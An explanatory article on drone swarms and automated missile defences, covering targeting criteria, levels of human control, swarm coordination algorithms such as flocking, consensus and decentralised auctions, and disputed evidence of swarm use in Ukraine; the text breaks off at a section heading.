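# Drone swarms and automated missile defence: how they work, how they fail and how people supervise them

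## What are drone swarms, automated missile defences and pre-defined criteria?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information and adjust their actions to one another without a person steering each one. An automated missile defence combines radar, computers and a gun or interceptor missiles. It detects incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft and can fire at them faster than a person could decide to. Armed forces have used such defences for decades, while swarms are only now moving from testing into use. Both rely on pre-defined criteria, which are the conditions people set beforehand for when the machine treats something as a target and may engage it. The machine later applies these criteria, often in seconds, and sometimes in situations that nobody foresaw when writing them.

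Criteria that fit the situation badly lead to two kinds of error. A false engagement is a shot at something that is not a valid target, such as an airliner or a friendly jet. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat or to stop it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because criteria broad enough to include every missile will eventually include something that is not a valid target.

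### Swarms and mass attacks

News reports tend to call any large number of drones a swarm. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses the word for Iran's launches at Israel and for Russia's salvos against Ukraine, where the weapon is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that costs $20,000 to $50,000 to build. These are better described as mass drone attacks, because the drones launch together but do not coordinate in flight. The aim is often saturation, which means sending more objects than a defence can engage in the time available. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Iran accepted heavy losses in its 2026 salvos to saturate the region's defences and make them use up interceptors.

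Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that writes coordination software for drones, uses the word "swarm" much more narrowly. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Kryzhanivska (2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) that a swarm is a group in which every member has full information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. If the group loses a drone, the rest divide up its work.

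By that standard Russia does not have swarms. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, explained why in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026). Russia launches drones by the hundred, but they fly some 200 kilometres and reach the target area at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. Some Russian munitions carry radios that link them into a network for command and control, but Pavlenko still calls the result a "combination attack", so a radio link is evidently not enough to make a swarm. He also said that swarming software was not yet combat proven, which is hard to reconcile with Swarmer's count of more than 100,000 combat missions unless most of those missions did not meet the company's own definition.

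Much of what people call swarming falls somewhere in between. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", in which one person directs many vehicles and software does part of the work. Drone light shows, which people sometimes cite as evidence of Chinese swarming power, are entirely pre-programmed. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks imagines a battle in which one side flies 500 drones in scripted formations under a single operator. The essay counts a group as a true swarm only if it adapts as it goes, without a central controller.

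Official definitions are looser. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) covers anything from three coordinated drones to thousands, "often without direct human control". NATO had no agreed definition when Haider and Schmidt, two German officers at a NATO-accredited centre for air power, wrote *Defining the Swarm* (2022). They proposed defining a swarm by its outward appearance, as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. Their reason was that a defender watching forty drones approach cannot see whether they share data or are flown by forty pilots, and so should assume a swarm until there is evidence otherwise. That assumption is sensible for a defender, but the narrow definition is more useful for explaining how a swarm selects targets and how it can go wrong, because both depend on its inner workings.

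### Three families of defence

Air and missile defences differ mainly in their range and what they can hit. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 of them and sorted them into three families. Close-in weapons, such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, are a last line of defence for a single ship or base, at ranges up to about 15 kilometres. Area defences, such as the American Patriot, fire surface-to-air missiles to protect a region, a military formation or a group of ships. Ballistic missile defences, such as the American THAAD, reach farthest and highest, and intercept missiles that arc up and fall on their targets at great speed. The boundaries between these families are not strict. Patriot also engages ballistic missiles, and many systems belong to larger networks that share radar data.

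*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air defence, the Mark 56, to work by Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, navies grew alarmed at how little time a low-flying missile leaves a crew to react. This concern led to Phalanx, which first went to sea on the USS *Coral Sea* in 1980. By 2017 SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

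### From detection to assessment

All of these systems go through roughly the same sequence.

1. **Detect.** A radar sends out radio signals and picks up the reflections.
2. **Track.** A computer joins repeated detections into a running estimate of one object's position and motion. This estimate is the track.
3. **Classify.** Software assigns the track to a type, for example aircraft or ballistic missile, usually on the basis of its speed and path. The result is the track's classification.
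4. **Decide.** The system ranks the threats, and either a person or the software settles whether to fire.
5. **Engage.** The gun fires or the launcher releases an interceptor.
6. **Assess.** Sensors check whether the target is still coming.

Larger systems spread this work over separate radars, command posts and launchers, while Phalanx does everything on one mount. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet on the gun, *MK 15* (2021), no other deployed close-in weapon can do everything from search to kill assessment by itself. The British Rapier missile takes only six seconds from detection to launch, according to SIPRI.

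During classification, many systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. Despite its name, IFF can positively identify only friends, as SIPRI points out. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply, so IFF cannot distinguish it from a missile. Most close-in weapons have no IFF.

There are three levels of human control over the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the system does not fire unless a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. At the third level no person is involved, as with a landmine, which explodes under enough weight whoever is standing on it. Most air defences can be set to either of the first two levels. Operators call the second automatic mode, in which the system engages whatever meets its criteria while a person watches. Patriot, Phalanx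 and systems similar to Phalanx have this mode. SIPRI found 154 military systems with some automated targeting function. In 50 of them the software only advised a person who made the decision, and 49 could engage without direct human involvement. Public information was not enough to classify another 31, and the remaining 24 were nearly all unarmed.

The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is not firm. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classify a person who approves a target picked by the program as "on the loop", because that person only reacts to the machine's selection. They argue that when an engagement runs at machine speed, the person can do no more than veto the target within a limited time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse. The British campaign group Article 36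 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in response to concerns like these. The phrase refers to a standard for how well people must understand a use of force and how much power they must have to intervene in it. Governments still disagree about what would meet that standard.

### Four layers of criteria

Pre-defined criteria come in four layers, which different people set at different times.

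The innermost layer is the target profile, which describes the target by its speed, trajectory, radar return or appearance. For Phalanx, SIPRI lists only three criteria: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set speed range, which the crew can adjust by hand. These three criteria do not distinguish a missile from an aircraft on the same course at the same speed.

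Limits on where and when a system can fire make up for some of the crudeness of target profiles. Air defence operators typically load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the system uses them to calculate where it can safely fire. Where a system will be used also affects which targets designers include in its profile. Phalanx at sea can engage fast attack boats as well as missiles, while its land-based version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

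Rules of engagement are orders that say when and against whom a force may fire. Unlike the first two layers, they apply to the people operating the system, who decide whether and how to switch it on. They change as a conflict changes, and armed forces seldom publish them. Bode and Watts count this among the main limits of their research, because an outsider can learn what a system can do without knowing how a given unit uses it.

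The last layer is the system's mode, which determines whether the system can fire once the criteria are met or needs a person's approval first. According to SIPRI, crews of ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for air and missile defence, reserve full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The mode also changes the consequences of errors in the other layers, such as a flaw in the target profile. When a person must approve the shot, such a flaw produces a bad suggestion, but in automatic mode it produces a false engagement unless someone steps in.

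Kupriienko described a swarm task with the same layers. Someone sends ten drones to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare vehicles thought to be in a designated area, which NATO doctrine calls a "kill box". The target profile is "tank or electronic warfare system", and the box sets the geographic limit. The person who assigns the task is responsible for ensuring that no civilians are inside, much as with rocket artillery, so the software does not handle this part of the rules of engagement. The drones' mode of operation is to work through "predefined priorities" without an operator approving each target. One operator can supervise the mission as a whole, but Kupriienko concedes that the operator cannot step in when something goes wrong, as they could with a single drone.

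The drones depend far more than Phalanx does on their criteria to avoid hitting the wrong target, although the two sets of criteria look alike on paper. Phalanx gets much of its safety from its surroundings, because few harmless things race towards a warship at sea. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, notes that older systems of this sort mostly stayed in one place, near their operator, with fixed target profiles. The kill box, however, covers ground that people can enter after the check for civilians. If a lorry drives in ten minutes after launch, its safety depends entirely on whether the drones' software can tell it from a tank.

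### "Automated" or "autonomous"?

Specialists have argued for years over whether to call such machines automatic or autonomous. Roboticists often call a machine automatic if it runs through a fixed sequence, and autonomous if its sensors determine what it does next. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner and Phalanx are both autonomous. A stricter definition reserves "autonomous" for a machine that can understand its commander's aim and choose how to achieve it. Britain's Ministry of Defence used the stricter definition in 2011 and again in 2017, requiring that a system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon came close to meeting this requirement, so Britain could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons while operating Phalanx. A House of Lords committee urged the government to align its definition with those of other countries, and the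 ministry has since softened its wording.

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and observe that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accepts that consequence and lists Phalanx among the early autonomous weapons. Commercial interests also make the term less clear. Bode and Watts quote evidence to the Lords committee that arms companies emphasise autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the United Nations. Lundgren and Wood conclude that no single definition is enough, and that people should add the details relevant to the system they are discussing. SIPRI takes a similar approach that is easier to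 use, which is to identify the function that runs without a person, since automatic navigation and automatic targeting raise quite different concerns.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Either word can describe a system with or without machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Missile defence systems have mostly not used it. SIPRI found that radars and fire control had improved a great deal since the Mark 56, but that the systems still compared measurements with preset values and responded by rule. Target recognition software dates from the 1970s and works in a related way, by checking a signature against a stored library. It cannot learn new signatures in the field. In 2017, machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments, partly because developers lacked training data and partly because they could not predict how a trained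 system would react to unfamiliar inputs.

That finding is now nine years old, and manufacturers disclose little. Bode and Watts suggest that artificial intelligence may already be extending the life of older guns, and cite an upgrade of the Dutch Goalkeeper that detects targets faster "partly due to new algorithms". This is weak evidence, since a new algorithm could equally be a better hand-written rule. The shift from hand-written rules to machine learning is clearer in the software that advises commanders. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how these decision-support systems have moved from the hand-built decision trees of the 1970s towards training on data. A defence with decades-old firing rules could therefore act on information from a much newer model trained on data.

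Swarms rely more on machine learning, especially to recognise objects. RUSI dates the turning point to 2015, when a much faster method of object detection appeared, along with a chip small enough to run such software on board a drone. Swarmer says that data from its combat missions inform its machine-learning models. Swarms also use a good deal of conventional programming, such as autopilots and the lists of priorities in Kupriienko's example. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the coordination between drones is learned.

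Some pre-defined criteria are easier to inspect than others. The speed band in Phalanx is a pair of numbers that a crew member can read and change. A person also chooses the word "tank" for a drone's target profile, but what the software accepts as a tank depends on its training images, and nobody can read that on a screen. The software may also make mistakes that no human would. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a lion so slightly that people could not see the change, and image-recognition software labelled it a library.

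## How do the drones in a swarm coordinate?

Outsiders cannot inspect the software of companies such as Swarmer, but university robotics groups have published the basic methods of coordination over several decades, often for mapping, surveying and search. A group of drones has to avoid collisions, agree on shared quantities such as an arrival time, and divide up its work. Different methods suit each problem, and a working swarm may run several at once.

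### Flocking

The rules for flocking come from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, a programmer at the computer company Symbolics, wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting every bird's path by hand. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of priority:

1. **Collision avoidance:** steer away from nearby flockmates.
2. **Velocity matching:** fly at the same speed and in the same direction as nearby flockmates.
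3. **Flock centring:** stay close to nearby flockmates.

No boid leads, and no part of the program stores the shape of the flock. Collision avoidance uses only the neighbours' positions, and velocity matching uses only their velocities. Velocity matching also prevents collisions before they are imminent, since two boids on the same course at the same speed will not meet soon. Flock centring pulls hardest on boids at the edges, whose neighbours are all on one side.

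The drawback is that nobody steers the flock directly. Reynolds compared the animator's job to that of a theatre director, who gives instructions and waits to see the performance. He enjoyed the flock's unpredictability at first, but less so as deadlines approached, and complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" His program also compared every boid with every other, so doubling the flock quadrupled the computation. Real flocks don't seem to be limited in size this way, and Reynolds mentions herring schools 17 miles long.

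Researchers still use the rules. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) turns them into formulas that score how well a group of real drones stays together, keeps a distance between its members and aligns. For *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), researchers flew drones outdoors near Bordeaux with software that can change the strength of alignment and attraction in mid-flight.

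Unlike boids, real drones learn their neighbours' positions by radio, late and with errors of a few metres, and they cannot stop at once. If a neighbour is flying at 8 metres per second, a one-second delay puts it 8 metres from its reported position. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) notes that flocking rules which work in an idealised simulation tend to make drones oscillate under these conditions. A drone reacts to where its neighbour was a moment ago and overshoots, and then the neighbour reacts to the overshoot.

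One flocking method ties velocity matching to braking distance. Two drones may fly at different velocities only if they could brake enough to remove the difference before they met, so drones close together must fly at nearly the same velocity. The method keeps the group together with virtual walls instead of steering each drone toward the centre of the flock.

The resulting model has 11 adjustable numbers that affect one another in complicated ways, so the team tuned them with an evolutionary algorithm. It tested 15,000 combinations of values in simulated ten-minute flights of 100 drones, creating new combinations from the best ones. The algorithm arrived at weak, long-range repulsion between drones, rather than the strong, short-range repulsion the researchers had expected. Combinations that caused an occasional collision could still score well overall, so the researchers increased the repulsion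 by hand before flying real drones.

### Agreeing on a number

Velocity matching is a case of something more general, which engineers call consensus. Each drone starts with its own value for some quantity, exchanges messages only with its neighbours, and ends up with the same value as everyone else. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the theory. In its step-by-step form, the rule is:

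x_i ← x_i + ε Σ(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is drone i's current value, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that sets how far the drone's value moves towards theirs in each round.

Suppose that four drones are to photograph a flood from four sides at the same moment. They plan to arrive after 100, 104, 110 and 118 seconds. They form a line, and each has a radio link only to the next. With ε = 1/3, the second drone compares its 104 with the 100 and the 110 on either side:

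104 + ⅓[(100 − 104) + (110 − 104)] = 104.7

The first drone has one neighbour and moves to 101.3. The third moves to 110.7 and the fourth to 115.3. Repeating the step gives:

| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 104.0 | 110.0 | 118.0 |
| 1 | 101.3 | 104.7 | 110.7 | 115.3 |
| 2 | 102.4 | 105.6 | 110.2 | 113.8 |
| 5 | 105.1 | 106.8 | 109.2 | 111.0 |
| 10 | 107.0 | 107.6 | 108.4 | 109.0 |
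| 20 | 107.9 | 108.0 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

They converge on 108, the average of the four starting values. The average never changes, because in each exchange one drone adds the same amount that its neighbour subtracts. No drone has the full list of starting values, and the first and fourth never exchange a message.

If the link between the second and third drones fails before the first round, the left-hand pair settles on 102 and the right-hand pair on 114, so the photographs are 12 seconds apart. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that a disconnected network cannot reach agreement unless all its members agreed to begin with. Each pair also converges faster than the four did together, so a drone that checks only its neighbours' values will detect quick and complete agreement. If the link fails after ten rounds instead, the pairs settle on about 107.3 and 108.7, which is probably close enough for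 photographs.

If ε is too large, the drones overcorrect. With ε = 1, after four rounds the second drone plans to arrive at 128 seconds and the third at 86. Adding links speeds up agreement. If all four drones were linked to one another, ε = 1/4 would bring them to 108 seconds in a single round, but that takes six links where the line needs three. Replacing a few short links with long ones, without adding any, also greatly speeds up agreement in large networks, according to Olfati-Saber and colleagues.

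Drones can reach consensus on a plan that doesn't work. If the fourth drone cannot arrive before 118 seconds, agreeing on 108 seconds is useless. The drones should instead agree on the latest time, with each adopting the largest value it receives. If one drone never changes its value, all the others drift towards it. This is useful when that drone is a deliberate leader, but a drone whose software has frozen at 118 has the same effect. Two drones stuck on different values prevent the swarm from reaching agreement.

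Drones can use the same rule to hold a formation if each one aims for a fixed offset from its neighbour's position rather than the position itself.

### Dividing up the work by auction

To divide up jobs, the drones need a different kind of agreement, in which each job goes to a different drone and they all accept who has which job. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes two algorithms that combine an auction with consensus, so that no auctioneer is needed. In the simpler one, each drone takes one job at a time.

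Suppose that three drones have three fields to survey. A drone bids higher for a field the better placed it is to do the job:

| | North field | Middle field | South field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Drone B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Drone C | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Each drone keeps its own table of the highest bid it knows of for each field and which drone made it. It picks the field where its own bid is highest, leaving out any where it can't beat the bid in its table. A and B both start by claiming North, and C claims Middle. When they exchange tables, A's bid of 9 for North replaces B's 8 in B's table, so B gives up North and bids 6 for Middle. That beats C's 5, so C moves to South. A could outbid B for Middle, but each drone takes only one field and A already has North. The auction ends with A in North, B in Middle and C in South.

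These three bids add up to 19. Sending A to Middle and B to North would have scored 20, but the auction gave A the field it was best placed for. This greedy method can miss the best total, but it is fast and needs no central computer.

Drones can relay messages for one another. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, describes a version in which each drone sends only the entries that have changed and passes on updates about other drones, so drone C can learn of drone A's bid through drone B.

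If drone A crashes after the auction, its bid of 9 stays in the other two drones' tables. Neither B nor C can beat that bid, so North stays reserved for A. The remaining drones need a way to detect the loss, such as a time limit after which they treat a silent drone as lost and delete its claims. B and C then bid for North again, and B wins with the better bid. If A has lost only its radio and is still flying, the group will survey North twice, which is wasteful but harmless.

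Another solution is to make one robot the auctioneer. The 2022 survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* describes a scheme in which this robot auctions each new job and then monitors whether the winner completes it. This gives some protection if the winner fails, but the auctioneer can fail too.

The second algorithm by Choi and colleagues, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), lets each drone bid for an ordered list of jobs. A drone adds the job that is worth most given the route it has already planned, then compares its claims with its neighbours'. If a drone plans to survey North, then Middle, then South, and another drone outbids it for Middle, it has to release South as well, because it calculated its bid for South assuming it would be coming from Middle.

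CBBA guarantees that no two drones end up with the same job. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2026 paper, still uses it as the standard for comparison. The paper criticises CBBA for treating jobs as independent even when several lie close together, and proposes that robots bid for whole groups of neighbouring jobs.

### Central, leader-based and decentralised designs

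All the methods so far can run with or without a central controller. For example, a single computer could run the same auction for all the drones. Designers choose between three broad arrangements, and many real systems mix them.

| | Central | Leader-based | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Communication load** | Every drone reports to one station and receives orders back, so traffic piles up there | Low, since followers need only the leader's movements or messages | Each drone broadcasts to those in range, so load grows with crowding |
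| **Delay** | A round trip to the station before any drone reacts | Short near the leader, longer for drones that depend on relays | Quick reactions to neighbours, but several rounds to agree as a group |
| **Robustness** | Losing the station or its link stops all new planning | Losing the leader leaves the others without a goal, unless another takes over | The rest carry on after a loss, but can split into groups that disagree |

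Central planning suits drones that are too small to do much computing. In the experiment for *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm* (2025), 24 tiny quadcopters crossed a laboratory containing obstacles that included a ladder, a bicycle and two chairs. One computer planned every path and broadcast it to the drones, which lacked the hardware to plan their own. The drones' positions came from a motion-capture system (cameras around the room that track markers on each drone), which would not be available outdoors.

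A drone can lead others without a radio. *PACNav* (2023) reports a test in which four drones flew through a forest without communicating, and only one knew where to go. Each of the others chose a companion to follow by watching how the rest moved. Over time, more of them chose the informed drone, and the group reached its goal after 300 seconds. The drawback is that a follower can react only to what it sees.

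Radio is usually the main constraint on decentralised swarms. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) give figures for a swarm of eight drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They had found central control too unreliable over the low-power radios that small drones can carry, so each drone broadcast its own data. Messages typically took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive, and on average a drone received only about 60 per cent of those it should have. The system had enough computing power for 3,968 drones, but they expect the network to fail long before that. Swarmer's definition of a swarm, in which every member has full information about all the others, is therefore hard to meet. If every drone sent a separate message to every other drone, each round would take 870 messages for 30 drones and 9,900 for 100. Broadcasting cuts this to one transmission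 per drone, but the transmissions still compete for the same airwaves.

Decentralised drones can also share a weakness that is not apparent from their software. All eight of Phillips's drones, for example, relied on GPS for both position and time.

### Learned policies and language models

People designed Reynolds's rules and CBBA by hand, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning the drones learn their behaviour by trial and error. Simulated drones repeat a task many thousands of times, and training strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, such as covering ground and avoiding trees. The result, called a policy, is usually a neural network that converts each drone's sensor readings directly into a movement.

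Training a network helps where good rules are hard to write. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) applies this method to drones that have to move as a group without radio, using only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A person writing rules for that task would have to anticipate how another drone looks when it is half hidden behind a branch. A trained network also runs quickly in flight, because the slow work of training is already done.

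A trained policy is harder to predict than hand-written rules. Vásárhelyi's team could turn up the repulsion by hand because they knew what each of their 11 numbers meant. A trained policy is as hard to interpret as a drone's learned method of recognising a tank, and no single number in it controls repulsion. Drones trained together also learn to rely on each other's behaviour, so changing one drone's policy may disrupt the others. Simulations also leave out some of the delays and gusts of real flight, and these omissions can matter even more for a policy that has learned to exploit the simulation's quirks.

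Language models are useful for planning what a swarm should do. An operator could type "search the river bank first and keep two drones in reserve", and a model could turn this into a list of areas and priorities, which the drones could then divide among themselves by auction. A model that takes four seconds to answer can still help plan a search, but it is much too slow to prevent collisions, since a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time.

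A plan written by a language model can read well and still be wrong. It might leave out a required field or send a drone beyond the range of its battery. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are unreliable as standalone planners wherever a plan has to be correct. In the system it describes, which has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft, learned models propose actions and a separate set of fixed rules can veto them. Language models only translate people's intentions and help them review the evidence. Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, the company that built the system, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument also rests partly on an analysis from 2024, and language models have become far better planners since then. But a separate check is useful even with a good planner, because a planner that is right 99 times in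 100 gives no warning of the hundredth case, and a simple program can test every plan for missing fields and routes beyond battery range.

A check of this kind makes the swarm safer but not fully predictable. The rules can prevent a flight beyond battery range, but people can't tell from them which of the many acceptable plans the model will choose.

### Outdoor flights

The swarms flown outdoors in published research are much smaller than the pre-programmed fleets used in light shows. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling groups of robots and found that only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment and 1 per cent involved more than three drones.

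In 2018, Vásárhelyi and colleagues reported on a flock of 30 quadcopters, then the largest to fly outdoors without central control. The drones flew at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second inside virtual walls 200 to 260 metres apart, for 10 to 15 minutes, without colliding. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 12 to 30 metres, and the closest approaches from about 5 to 15. The safety margin was smaller than these distances suggest, because satellite positioning was off by 2 to 3 metres and radio contact could drop out for about a second. In the flights without obstacles, the flock bounced back and forth along the diagonal at 4 metres per second and flew in circles at 8, though nobody had programmed either pattern. In simulations of 100 drones at 32 metres per second, a one-second delay led to an average of 3.5 collisions per run. With a shorter delay and enough radio range, there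 were no collisions.

The Budapest group later flew 100 drones at once, each heading for its own destination. Gábor Vásárhelyi told ABC News in 2024 that once the drones have their task, "we can switch off the ground control station".

In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China flew ten drones through a dense bamboo forest. Each drone carried stereo cameras, which judge distance from two slightly different views, and a computer that processed the images and communicated with the other drones (DroneXL, 2022). The drones had to find their own way between trunks and branches and over uneven ground. ScienceAlert mentioned conservation mapping and disaster relief as possible uses.

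The openly published results of 2025 and 2026 mostly continue in that direction, with fewer drones than in Budapest but harder surroundings or more computing on board. In *Primitive-Swarm* (2025), each drone chose from 109 short flight paths stored on board, which takes much less computing than working out a new path. The drones flew at up to 1 metre per second among obstacles about a metre apart, with no outside computer or positioning system. *An Efficient Real-Time Planning Method for Swarm Robotics* (2025) used central planning. Its swarm reached 2 metres per second among sparser obstacles, and the drones stayed at least 0.8 metres apart. The planner staggered their arrival at narrow gaps so that they did not all try to pass at once.

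*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) shows how much swarm coordination depends on laboratory conditions. Researchers flew 15 tiny drones indoors with motion capture, but only four larger ones outdoors, where the drones found their position by lidar. The method simulates many possible futures before each move, and the onboard computers could run fewer of these than the workstation used for the simulation experiments.

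*SwarmNxt* (2026) offers other laboratories an open-source design for drones and their software. In its main test of collision avoidance, six drones started in a circle and swapped places. Each planned only 1.2 seconds ahead and kept a safety radius of 0.45 metres.

In tests by Phillips and colleagues, eight drones avoided collisions by broadcasting where they could go next. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for positioning errors, and sent it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked. A rough calculation makes the box too large and causes false alarms, but a more exact one may take too long on a small computer. Each box stays valid for about eight broadcasts, so the drones can tolerate some lost messages. If four in ten messages were lost at random, a drone would miss eight in a row only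 about once in 1,500 tries. Real losses often come in bursts, so the true risk is probably higher. To try to cause a collision, the researchers interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same height. As the drones closed in, their boxes grew and overlapped, and they stopped and hovered until the ground station sent the all-clear.

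## What have drone swarms done in combat and trials?

Armed forces have flown larger groups of drones than university laboratories, but they publish much less about the results. Most public evidence about swarms in combat comes from Ukraine, and much of it from the company Swarmer and the soldiers who use its software. American trials are better documented because several companies and universities took part, but those swarms faced no real enemy.

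### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The fullest account of a swarm in combat is the Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025). Its main sources were Kupriienko of Swarmer and a senior Ukrainian officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times. Analysts told the newspaper that this was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

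A common mission uses three drones against a Russian trench. An operator gives them an area to search and the command to attack. A reconnaissance drone finds the position and maps a route for two others, which carry small bombs. The drones then decide among themselves which one releases its bombs and when, and can adapt if one runs out of battery. They could make this choice through an auction of the kind described earlier, but the newspaper did not report which method Swarmer uses.

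The officer said other units had flown up to eight drones together, and Kupriienko said Swarmer had tested 25. The company was also preparing a test with 100, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, which is probably a simpler task because people can choose the drop points in advance.

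Cherevko reports that the software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A typical mission still uses one person per drone. The crew reduction would be much larger with 25 drones, if three people could still manage them.

The Journal is less clear about when the operator authorises the attack, saying that the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator approves the strike after the reconnaissance drone has found something, or gives a standing order before anyone knows what the drones will find. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* takes it to mean approval after a target is identified. In that case, a person is in the loop for the choice of target, and the drones decide only the order and timing. With a standing order, the person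 approves an area and the software decides what in it counts as a target.

Swarmer's executives have described strikes both with and without human approval of each target. Alex Fink, who runs its American side, told the news agency AFP that people choose the targets (*Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, Kyiv Post, 2026). He said that either the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots take over for the attack, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target". But in Kupriienko's kill-box example, the drones work through a list of priorities without approval for each target. Units may use both arrangements, and nobody has published how often they use each.

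### A hundred thousand missions, or still testing?

Swarmer says its technology was first used in combat in April 2024 and had been used in more than 100,000 combat missions by February 2026. But Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's Defense AI Center, told AFP in 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said the country's projects were not large-scale but were growing, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. RUSI also found that swarms had not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields.

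Both accounts can be true, because they probably describe different things. Swarmer licenses its software to drone manufacturers, and its total is for combat missions, not specifically for coordinated attacks by several drones. It could include flights in which the software flew drones to an area and human pilots took over. Tsvok was probably thinking of the large, coordinated groups that Ukraine hopes to have. A few units could fly three-drone missions every week while the armed forces as a whole are still deciding what to adopt.

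The total also seems to cover more than missions like those in the Journal's account. The officer's unit had used the software a little over 100 times in about a year. At that rate, around 550 units would be needed to fly 100,000 missions between April 2024 and February 2026, though some units may fly far more often. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, an article about the Journal's report, put the total at only "more than 10,000". If that figure was current in September 2025, Swarmer's users must have flown more than 500 missions a day over the following five months, but the figure may have been out of date.

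Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq in 2026, and a large mission total impresses investors. Tsvok told AFP there were many things he could not say. A breakdown of the missions by number of drones and by what the human pilots did would settle most of the disagreement.

Two well-known Ukrainian operations are poor evidence for swarming. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, 117 drones attacked Russian strategic bombers at their bases. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" because the drones used autopilot software and machine vision, but President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones, without infantry. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that people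 operated these machines manually by remote control.

So far, the clearer gains have come from making single drones more autonomous. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, who buy and build the equipment, not on a controlled trial. Drones with AI features were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones in total. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian drone autonomy company The Fourth Law, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped" and compared the focus on them to obsessing over the italics button in Microsoft Word. His company sells other kinds of autonomy, but the CSIS figures partly support his view.

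### The Chasiv Yar report

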